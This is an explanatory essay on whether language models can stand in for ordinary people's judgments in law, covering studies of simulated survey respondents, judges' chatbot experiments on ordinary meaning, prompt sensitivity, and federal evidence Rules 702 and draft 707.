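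The available tests give reason to doubt that models can judge political slant reliably. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. These results show that models' mistakes about slant can be systematic, though critics of "woke AI" might have expected the models to see too little left-wing slant in neutral news rather than too much.

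Correlations with human ratings can't show whether a model places every response too far to the left or right. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three model judges and three volunteers from the researchers' lab rated 100 responses on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The models' average ratings correlated at 0.626 with the people's. The correlation would have been the same if the models had rated every response one point further to the right, even though many left-leaning responses would then have counted as neutral. An auditor should therefore also report the average difference between the models' ratings and people's, separately for Republicans and Democrats.

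*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, shows how to make such an audit more independent. Its main judge was a Claude model, and none of the tested models came from Anthropic. A second judge, from another company, rescored every pair of responses, and the two judges ranked the models consistently. Both judges also rescored some pairs with the countries' names hidden, which made little difference. Two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores, and the main judge agreed reasonably well with them. Hiding names would work less well for American politics, because a judge can tell which side an argument for gun control is on even if no party is named.

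Surveys as large as the one by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall are too expensive to repeat for every new model. Hall suggested to Harrison that companies could regularly survey small groups and train models to predict their reactions, but said in May 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately. An agency that needs only average ratings could still use a model's predictions now, correcting the average for each party by having Republicans and Democrats rate a random sample of the same outputs.

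## The reasonable person and ordinary meaning

A survey can show how politically slanted people find a chatbot's answers. Courts often face the harder question of what a reasonable person would do or understand. The reasonable person is an imaginary figure against whom the law measures real behaviour. A shop that leaves a spill on the floor is negligent if it took less care than a reasonable person would have, and an advertisement is generally deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable consumer.

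### A description or a standard

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the reasonable person describes ordinary people or sets a standard for them. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) traces the figure to an 1837 English case that referred to a man "of ordinary prudence", a phrase that seems to describe ordinary people. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand took a different view in a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually common care, but held that courts must have the last word because a whole industry can be careless.

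Hand later expressed the standard as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a $200 mat would remove a 1 in 100 chance of a $50,000 injury. The expected loss is $500, so a shop without the mat is negligent. Even if a model correctly predicted that 80% of shoppers consider the mat unnecessary, the shop would still be negligent under the formula.

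A court might also want to know either what people usually do or what they should do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a spill in a grocery store, where a court could ask how long stores usually take to clean up or how long they should take. Kevin Tobia surveyed over 200 people in 2018 and found that their idea of a reasonable amount tends to fall between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. People's judgments of reasonableness therefore partly reflect how they think others ought to behave, so predicting those judgments is not the same as predicting what people do.

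Arbel sorts legal tests by how much they depend on such facts. Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer is mostly a factual question, and so is how ordinary speakers would understand the words of a statute. By the same reasoning, the reaction of copyright law's ordinary observer is also a factual question, though Arbel doesn't use this example. The Hand formula and many constitutional tests are mostly about values. Negligence, consent and the interpretation of contracts often mix the two. Arbel thinks predictions of lay opinion have some use even where values decide the case, because a judge who writes that "no reasonable person" would think something may be presenting a choice as a fact, and would have to defend that choice if a prediction were available.

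### Three studies repeated with simulated people

To test whether models can supply those facts, Arbel repeated three published studies with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The eight models included GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arbel presented each scenario in a fresh session so that a model could not adjust its answer in one condition to fit its answer in another. He ran each study with and without personas, such as a 61-year-old Hispanic woman who leans Democrat.

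The first study, by Christopher Jaeger, asked 99 people how negligent someone was for skipping a precaution. Jaeger varied whether 90% or 10% of people take the precaution, and whether it was cheap enough to be worth taking. The second, by Roseanna Sommers, described a customer who buys a product only to earn reward points. In one version the shop assistant lies about what the product is, and in the other about whether it earns points. Participants thought the lie about points mattered more to the customer, yet they thought the customer had consented more in that version. The table gives the models' results with personas.

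| Effect | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence: precaution is common instead of rare (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Negligence: precaution is cheap instead of costly (21-point scale) | +1.11, not significant | +4.41 |
| Deception: lie about points matters more (7-point scale) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| Deception: lie about points leaves more consent (7-point scale) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

The models reproduced the direction of every effect. Like people, they gave more weight to what others do than to cost, although legal textbooks stress cost. Seven of the eight also reproduced the odd result about consent. Arbel concludes that the models learned from how ordinary people argue, not only from legal writing.

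The models were much less accurate about the sizes of the effects. Custom had about 4.5 times as much effect as cost on the judgments of Jaeger's participants, but only 2.2 times as much on the models' judgments. Arbel suggests that the human study may have been too small to detect a real effect of cost. That can't fully explain the difference, because the 95% range for the human effect ends at 2.56, well below the models' 4.41. The textbooks may have influenced the models somewhat after all.

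The models would have given a court the wrong answer about whether people think the customer consented. After the lie about points, people rated the customer's consent at 4.72 out of 7, above the midpoint, while the models rated it at 2.42. A judge could still learn something from the models about which lie does more damage to consent. Arbel similarly recommends using models to find out what tends to matter to people, but not how much it matters.

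The third study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, described a $2.99 fee that a company had hidden in the small print after promising there would be none. Like lay participants, all eight models judged that a court would probably enforce the fee, that the customer had consented to it only to some extent, and that it was unfair. But legally trained participants had ranked enforceability, consent and fairness in the same order, so the pattern does not show whose views the models reflect. Five of the eight models gave scores closer to those of lay people than to those of lawyers, which could easily be chance.

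In the negligence study, personas brought the effect of cost closer to the human result but moved the effect of custom further away. None of the studies tested whether a persona can stand in for a narrow audience, a use Arbel illustrates with Leonard v. PepsiCo (1999). In that case, a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a television advertisement had offered for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the claim without a trial because no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Arbel proposes that a judge in such a case could consult models playing the teenagers Pepsi was targeting. The results of Occhipinti and colleagues on offensiveness and of Kim and colleagues on portraits give reason to doubt that this would work.

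The original articles for all three replications appeared in 2020 and 2021, so the models may have read them, and starting fresh sessions does not remove that possibility. Arbel acknowledges that some leakage is possible. Running one model a thousand times precisely estimates that model's tendencies but does not add a thousand people to the sample. The number of models, which was seven or eight, is a better measure of how far the findings generalise than the number of runs.

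### Twenty-five questions about what is reasonable

Patel and colleagues asked for numbers instead. They recruited 500 people online and gave them 25 questions, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. About half gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the amount they thought ideal. The researchers then asked 26 models from six developers for the reasonable amount, 20 times per question. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without showing any reasoning, so current models might do better.

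Many of the models' answers fell within the range of human answers. On two questions, about delays to building work and inappropriate comments by a colleague, the researchers found no significant difference of any kind between models and people. On 19 of the 25 questions, models tended to give higher or lower numbers than people. This tendency was usually moderate but was extreme on four questions, where a randomly chosen model answer would fall on the same side of a randomly chosen human answer at least 80% of the time.

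The widest of these gaps concerned how many days the government can detain an immigrant to remove them from the country. The median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for models. At least half of the model answers would allow a 60-day detention, while at least half of the people would allow no more than 10 days. A court that polled the models about a 60-day detention would get the public's view backwards. Patel and colleagues write that no median was wildly different from the human one, but that is hard to accept when one was nine times as large.

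A possible explanation is that the models recalled the 90-day period that American immigration law sets for removing someone after a final order, although the question asked for a judgment. Patel and colleagues think it unlikely that the answers to such questions appear in training data, but a plausible answer to the detention question does.

The detention question was also part of a pattern, in which models tended to favour the government and companies.

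| Question | Median for people | Median for models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Police tracking of a suspect's car without a warrant | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
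| Length of a ban on working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

The paper reports the medians for tracking in days, but the question asked for weeks. The researchers did not design the questions to detect a lean, and some of their other results point the opposite way. Models tended to set a lower price than people did for a permit to demonstrate in a public park, and to tolerate fewer data breaches at a technology company. The pattern is not yet established, but it is worth testing with questions written for that purpose.

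Models' answers were also slightly closer to those of men, white people, people aged 45 or over and people with a degree. Patel and colleagues treated each set of 25 answers as a profile and calculated how similar the models' profiles were to those of each group. The difference was largest for education: a simulated profile of people with degrees would be closer to the models' than one of people without degrees about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if education made no difference. The differences are statistically significant largely because the team simulated thousands of profiles. People's own answers differed significantly between groups on only three of the 25 questions, so there was little room for the models' answers to be closer to one group's than another's.

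### Answers that cluster

Models and people differed more in how widely their answers were spread than in any of these leans. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers clustered. Almost all the models gave 24 hours as the landlord's notice period. On the price of a permit, at least half of the model answers were exactly $50, while half of the people gave an answer at least $75 away from the human median. Patel and colleagues say the models treat a flexible standard as if it were a fixed rule.

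Detention was an exception, because answers varied much more across models than across people. Half of the human answers were within 8 days of the human median, while half of the model answers were within 60 days of the model median. An auditor therefore can't assume that model answers are always too uniform and simply widen their spread.

Models' answers also cluster when the survey questions are open-ended. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers from models and people about how drone operators should handle personal data. The models' answers were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347 for people's. The typical model answer covered four themes, while the typical human answer covered one. Despite this breadth, only 11.1% of the model answers mentioned deleting the data, which 29.6% of people wanted.

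The clustering of model answers matters for cases like Leonard, because a judge who ends a case without a trial has to find that reasonable people could not disagree. The judge therefore needs to know how much opinion varies, and in particular whether a substantial minority sees things differently. *Generative Interpretation* (2023), by Arbel and David Hoffman, describes research showing that judges, like lay people, already overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract. A survey could correct that error, but near-identical model answers might strengthen it.

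### Judge Newsom's experiments

Judges face a similar question when they interpret the words of a statute or contract. Many American judges start from ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary speakers of English would understand the text. They usually rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language. During a Supreme Court argument, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers.

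Arbel and Hoffman proposed using language models instead. One of their methods converts phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close the lists are. In an example from *Judge AI* (2026), the word "flood" in an insurance policy was closer to "heavy rainfall" than to "burst pipe".

Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co., decided by a federal appeals court in 2024, concerned a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline on which a girl was later hurt. The contractor's insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping". The court decided the case without having to define the word, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a concurrence (a separate opinion that does not bind other courts) describing how he had asked chatbots for its ordinary meaning. He argued that models learn from everything from novels to comment threads and can therefore predict how ordinary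 people use words. But according to *From Dictionaries to AI*, he wrote only that models "might—might—inform" a judge's analysis.

Later that year, in United States v. Deleon, the court had to decide whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" the victim, which can lengthen the robber's sentence. Newsom asked three chatbots about the phrase ten times each, found that the answers varied slightly but agreed in substance, and concluded that models could have a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries. Repeating the same question shows how much a model's answers vary by chance, but not whether different wording would have changed them or whether people would agree with them.

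Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals has also used a chatbot, in his case to check a claim about common knowledge. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how he asked it, in an animal cruelty case, whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour when it is 98°F (37°C) outside. This is a safer use than Newsom's, because we can check the answer against veterinary evidence. To check a chatbot's answer about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", we would have to ask ordinary speakers.

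### Changing the question

Critics first attacked the reliability of the method. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, warn that the design of chatbots invites judges to misuse them. They tried to reword Newsom's two questions to get the opposite answers, and subtle changes were enough. Because they were looking for wordings that would reverse the answers, this shows what a determined lawyer could do but not how often ordinary changes in wording change the answer.

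Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, ran a more systematic test, asking 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 short insurance claim scenarios based on real policies. Each question came in nine versions that should all lead to the same decision. Some reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the person was "not covered" or whether the model disagreed with a statement.

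The model reached the same decision on every version in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. That figure overstates the problem, because most of the models were small and some of the versions contain double negatives that confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, reached the same decision on at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Still, a party to a lawsuit could try all nine versions and show the judge only the most favorable one.

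Newer models are less sensitive to wording. Purushothama and colleagues report that in a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal problems in the calm or distressed language of ordinary people and found that three leading models ranged from almost unaffected to significantly affected. A court would therefore have to test the specific model it used.

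### Agreement with ordinary readers

Consistent answers can still be wrong, and the same follow-up found that GPT-5 still did not track human judgments well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) similarly reports that the best current models agree with people to some extent but sometimes give implausible answers.

Purushothama and colleagues could compare the models with people because an earlier study had collected about 30 people's answers to each scenario. Three of the 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so they can't have been responding to the facts. GPT-4 did best. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the policy covered the loss. They predicted the majority's answer in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". The 83% overstates how well GPT-4 would do for a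 judge, because the researchers used the human answers, which a judge would not have, to decide how high its probability had to be to count as a "yes".

GPT-4's confidence was also a poor guide to how many people agreed with it. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 gave "covered" a probability 85 percentage points higher than "not covered", but only 17% of people thought she was covered. A judge who took the model's confidence as a sign of consensus would have concluded that most people thought she was covered, when most thought she was not.

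Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that is wrong about one time in six is not good enough for courts. Eric Martínez (2025), whose study used real disputes that courts had already decided, views similar numbers more favourably. He found that GPT-4 matched the majority of lay people on 78% of his questions, at least as often as the courts had. The disagreement is about what to compare the model with. 78% may be an improvement on a judge's intuition, but there is little reason to accept a prediction that is wrong about a fifth of the time if the alternative is a survey of the people whose understanding matters.

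Some of those errors are less serious because opinion was nearly even, and with 30 answers per scenario, the apparent majority can then be due to chance. When Martínez kept only the questions with a clear majority, agreement rose to 83%, so near-even splits explain some of the errors but not most.

### Could a model work like a dictionary?

Arbel and Newsom both propose that judges consult models alongside other sources and remain free to disagree with them. Arbel compares models to a dictionary and would have judges disclose the model and prompt so that the other side can try alternatives. Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, thinks practical problems make widespread use of models undesirable for now but expects their use to grow anyway. Waldon and colleagues, despite their criticism, also end with advice on using models responsibly alongside other tools.

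The comparison has some merit. Judges can already choose whichever dictionary suits them, and a dictionary does not show how common each sense of a word is or whether people would apply the word to a trampoline. Supporters quoted in *Ambiguity Collapse* argue that models could come closer to the majority's reading than a judge with a dictionary, and make judges more consistent.

But a dictionary usually lists several senses and leaves the choice to the reader, whereas a chatbot tends to give only one. The main objection in *Ambiguity Collapse* is that a single answer can close off a disagreement that the law should take seriously. Suppose that 60 of 100 ordinary readers think an insurance policy excludes a loss and 40 think it covers it. A model that perfectly predicts the majority view will output "not covered", and a judge who relies on it will rule for the insurer. But American courts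 generally interpret an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour, and a 60–40 split among careful readers is good evidence of ambiguity. A judge who saw the split might well rule for the customer, so an accurate prediction of the majority view can still lead to the wrong result.

A judge could ask a better question by having the model estimate what share of readers would choose each meaning, but models need testing on that too. When Brandon Waldon and other colleagues tried an early OpenAI model on the same insurance scenarios in 2023, it overestimated how much people agreed, though including worked examples in the prompt reduced the error. Courts also should not assume that a sophisticated model adds much. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and found that they did not always predict survey answers better than a simple measure of how similar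 the questions were in meaning.

The case for simulating people also depends on surveys of real people being expensive. Arbel cites an estimate of $65,000 for a federal survey. Patel and colleagues paid their 500 participants an average of $12.57 an hour for a questionnaire that took under seven minutes, or about $700 in total before fees. Designing and defending a fair survey costs far more than paying the participants, and volunteers on a website are not a random sample of the public. But a judge can ask 100 ordinary speakers what they think "landscaping" means for less than most lawyers charge for an hour.

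## Model judgments as evidence in court

Judge Newsom could consult a chatbot without permission, but a party who wants a jury to hear a model's judgment must first satisfy the rules of evidence. In US federal courts, the main obstacle is Rule 702, which governs expert testimony. A pending copyright case in California may show how the rule applies to such judgments.

### How courts screen an expert's method

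Under Rule 702, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. The judge decides this before the jury hears the expert. In *Memorandum Opinion* (2023), a ruling in the copyright case Thomson Reuters v. Ross, Judge Bibas also asks whether the expert is qualified and whether the testimony fits the dispute.

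Since 2023 the rule has stated that each requirement must more likely than not be met. Many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

The best-known guidance on reliability comes from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant specialists generally accept it. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the court extended this approach to all expert testimony and let judges decide which factors suit the case.

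### The Daubert factors and a model judge

A model's judgments are easy to test, because the model can label items that people have already labelled. But the test is informative only if it uses the same model version and prompt as the expert's analysis.

An expert can also try several prompts and report only the one that gives the result they want. Suppose each of ten prompts has a 5% chance of leading the model to wrongly judge two texts similar. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Prompts given to the same model tend to produce the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but an opponent who sees only the successful prompt cannot estimate it. The expert can avoid this problem by using other texts to choose the prompt before seeing the disputed ones.

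Lawyers may be able to keep unsuccessful prompts secret. In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), lawyers for a group of authors had written prompts to test ChatGPT. A federal judge in California protected the prompts they had not used in their complaint, because the prompts revealed the lawyers' legal thinking. Experts who testify generally have to disclose the data they considered, so an opponent should ask who ran the first tests.

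How low an error rate the expert can demonstrate depends on the number of test items. A model that makes no mistakes on 50 items could still have an error rate of almost 6%, because a model with that rate would get all 50 right about one time in 20. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 items without a mistake.

Standards are a weakness for models that run on a provider's servers because, unlike the loudness formula, they can change or disappear between the expert's report and the trial. If the expert saved the model's outputs, the other side can check those answers but can't try the same model on new examples. An expert can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

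An expert could easily show that researchers widely use model judges and publish tests of them. But acceptance of the general technique is weak support for a particular use of it, because Omar and colleagues found that a model that does well on one task can fail on another.

### The Mosaic litigation

In the California case, five authors sued the software company Databricks and its subsidiary Mosaic ML. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Leave to Amend* (2025), they alleged that Mosaic ML had trained its MPT language models on a dataset containing some of their works. They later asked to add a claim about Databricks' newer DBRX models.

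In a lawsuit brought by authors, the plaintiffs' expert used a language model to test whether another model had memorised authors' works and styles. The defendants argued that prompting ChatGPT and "parroting" its outputs does not make someone an expert, as *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 1 July. The plaintiffs replied in August that their witness is an expert in training and using language models and easily passes what they call a low bar for admissibility (Mealey's, *Authors*, 2026).

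Neither report mentions a comparison between ChatGPT's answers and those of human readers, the evidence that would matter most for style. An expert in how language models work is qualified to run the test, but that expertise does not show that ChatGPT can recognise an author's style. The 2023 amendment also makes it harder to argue that doubts about the method are for the jury alone to decide.

Experts routinely rely on software, and Rule 702 lets the judge examine whether it is reliable. The defendants' objection is therefore too broad if it means that an expert may never rely on a model. The stronger objection is that nobody can assess ChatGPT's judgments without knowing their error rate.

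If DBRX reproduces 50 consecutive words of a novel, an ordinary text search will find them, and the defendants can repeat the search. A model judge is more useful for identifying loose paraphrase and imitation of style, but its mistakes there are also harder to detect.

Even an accurate finding that two texts share a style would not prove memorisation, because a model can learn a style from reviews, quotations and imitators. The expert would need a control, as in a survey of consumer confusion. Suppose ChatGPT finds an author's style in 60% of passages from the disputed model and in 45% of passages from a similar model that was not trained on the author's books. Only the difference of 15 percentage points would suggest that the books had an effect, and other differences between the two models could explain some of it.

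The evidence also has to fit the legal question. Copyright does not protect a general style, so stylistic similarity could matter less to infringement than to fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission. In Kadrey v. Meta (2025), another judge in the same district suggested that AI-written books could harm the market for an author's work without copying its text. Imitations of an author's style might be evidence of such harm.

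The court has not yet ruled on the challenge to the expert. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reports that Judge Charles Breyer moved the hearing on challenges to experts from 30 October to 18 December 2026. The hearing also covers motions to decide the case without a trial, which Breyer could decide without relying on this expert. In the Ross case, Bibas put off the challenges to experts on substantial similarity until trial because he had not used their testimony in his earlier decision.

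### Other rulings on chatbot evidence

Courts have been more critical when nobody could reconstruct what the chatbot did. In Matter of Weber (2024), a New York state court considered a claim that a trustee had mismanaged a trust's money. A financial expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his estimate of the loss, but could not remember his prompt, identify Copilot's sources or explain how it reached its answer.

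The judge asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund would have become. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. He saw the variation as a reason to doubt Copilot's reliability. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should hold a hearing before admitting it. New York applies the older Frye test, under which specialists must generally accept a method for its results to be admissible. The expert said his profession accepted Copilot, but he could not cite a publication to support this.

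The three answers differed by only about 0.3%, which would rarely change a case. The missing prompt was a more serious problem, because without it nobody could repeat the expert's check. A spreadsheet would have shown each step of the calculation. A perception criterion has no such steps to check, so a party has to compare the model's judgments with people's.

In J.G. v. New York City Department of Education (2024), a law firm cited ChatGPT's estimate of a reasonable hourly rate to support its claim for fees. The judge rejected this evidence, partly because the firm had not identified the information behind the estimate. A reasonable rate depends on what similar lawyers in the market charge, and ChatGPT's answer was no substitute for evidence of that.

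In Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools (2025), by contrast, a federal judge in New York allowed an expert on tool design to testify even though he had used ChatGPT. The expert had formed his opinion from his own experience and consulted ChatGPT afterwards to confirm it. If the Mosaic expert's conclusions depend on ChatGPT's labels, as the defendants argue, Ferlito is little help to the authors.

### What Rule 707 would require

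Rule 702 applies to the Mosaic dispute because an expert is presenting the model's results. Furman says the rules may have a gap when a party offers a model's results without an expert, and his committee has drafted a new Rule 707 to fill it.

| How the model's verdict reaches the court | Current position | Under draft Rule 707 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert relies on it | Rule 702 applies | No change |
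| A witness who ran the program but does not understand it reports the result | Rule 702 does not clearly apply | The same reliability requirements as Rule 702 |
| A party submits a certified printout with no witness | The certificate shows where the output came from, not that it is reliable | The same reliability requirements as Rule 702 |

Furman's example of AI output is a program that determines how similar two works of art are. This is close to a perception criterion, but the rule might not cover every model judge, because it would apply only if the same statement from a human witness would count as expert testimony. Any witness might say "these pictures look alike to me," but it normally takes a survey expert to say "most buyers would think these pictures look alike." A party could try to avoid the rule by presenting a model's verdict as the first kind of statement. A court should resist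 this, because a model's output matters only as a prediction of how people react.

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft for comment, according to Eckert Seamans' *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707*. That draft covered "machine-generated" evidence but exempted simple scientific instruments. Of the 59 written comments received by the February 2026 deadline, 3 supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

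Many critics thought that "machine-generated" covered too much ordinary technology. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. The foundation and others feared that parties would treat the rule as permission to present AI output without an expert. Some critics wanted requirements written for machines. A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected that readers would have to translate vocabulary designed for human experts into terms that suit algorithms. Furman's report points out that separate requirements would subject the same output to different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

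In response, the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence", drop the exemption for instruments and require reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

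The explanatory note that accompanies the draft is more useful for assessing a model judge than the rule's text. It tells courts to consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system and, like the opposing party, have access to it
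- whether the opposing party has received enough information about how it works

The note advises courts to exclude the evidence in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But an expert could justify admitting it by describing how the developer trained the system and showing through validation studies that it makes few errors. This exception matters for language models because nobody can yet fully explain why a large model returned one label instead of another.

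On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its members unanimously agreed to discuss the revised version with technical experts and practising lawyers in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The committee scheduled its meeting for 15 October in Boston. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes the meeting's purpose as deciding whether Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes are needed and, if so, how to write them. It is not yet clear what the committee decided. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, which suggests that neither rule is close to adoption.

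### Does the rule fill a gap?

The Department of Justice wrote that Rule 707 "would serve little purpose", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The department's representative told the committee that judges can already require an expert when a party offers AI evidence, and that the problem has not yet come up in court. LexVisio (2026) reports that the American Bar Association also considers the rule redundant, because the existing rules on experts cover sophisticated computer analysis.

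Federal public defenders disagree that the problem is hypothetical, and their representative told the committee that AI evidence was already being used in their cases without an expert. The representative said that simply copying a phone's contents may not require an expert, but that using an AI tool to infer someone's main contacts from the messages is analyst's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702. The American College of Trial Lawyers supports the rule because it would stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards for human experts.

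Judges probably already have enough authority to exclude an untested model's judgment, but no rule clearly requires them to examine it. This gap would matter most to defendants whose lawyers lack the time or money to challenge AI evidence.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, agrees that evidence law has a gap but would fill it differently. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person had made that identification out of court, the hearsay rule would generally bar the officer from repeating it. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

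According to Furman's report, the current hearsay rule is a poor fit because its usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal would still block the officer's testimony unless an exception applied. A court deciding whether to make an exception for a model judge would need to know whether the model's answers are trustworthy, which requires validating the model.

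### Proving what an audience perceives

A party that relies on a model's judgment of what people would perceive would first need evidence of how people in the relevant audience respond. Suppose a claimant says that a baby-food label misleads parents about sugar. The manufacturer's expert uses a model to estimate the share of parents the label would mislead, and gets 10%. To evaluate that estimate, the expert needs surveys in which parents of young children read similar labels. Agreement between the model and university students, or between two models, would be little help.

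The expert then has to measure the model's errors on those labels. Suppose parents were surveyed about 40 other baby-food labels, and the model's estimates are right on average but its errors have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. If the errors are normally distributed, about 95% of the estimates would fall within 18 points of the survey result. The model's estimate of 10% would then be consistent with a true share anywhere from almost zero to 28%. A survey of 400 parents that found 10% would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the court would have good reason to ask why the manufacturer had not run one.

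If the 40 labels came from breakfast cereals instead, the error rate might not apply to baby food. The direction of the errors matters too. A model that usually underestimates how many parents a label misleads would favour the manufacturer, even if its average error were small.

The expert should also fix and record the model version, settings, full prompt, number of runs and method for combining the answers before applying the procedure to the disputed label. The other side should receive every output, including those from prompts the expert abandoned, and be able to run the same procedure on labels it chooses.

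Rule 702 requires expert testimony to help the jury, and even a well-validated model might not do so. Under the Ninth Circuit's intrinsic test for copyright, a prediction of the ordinary observer's reaction would mostly give jurors information they can get by looking at the works themselves. Jurors who have never bought baby food are less able to judge how parents read a label, so a survey of parents could help them, as could a model that has proved accurate at predicting parents' reactions.
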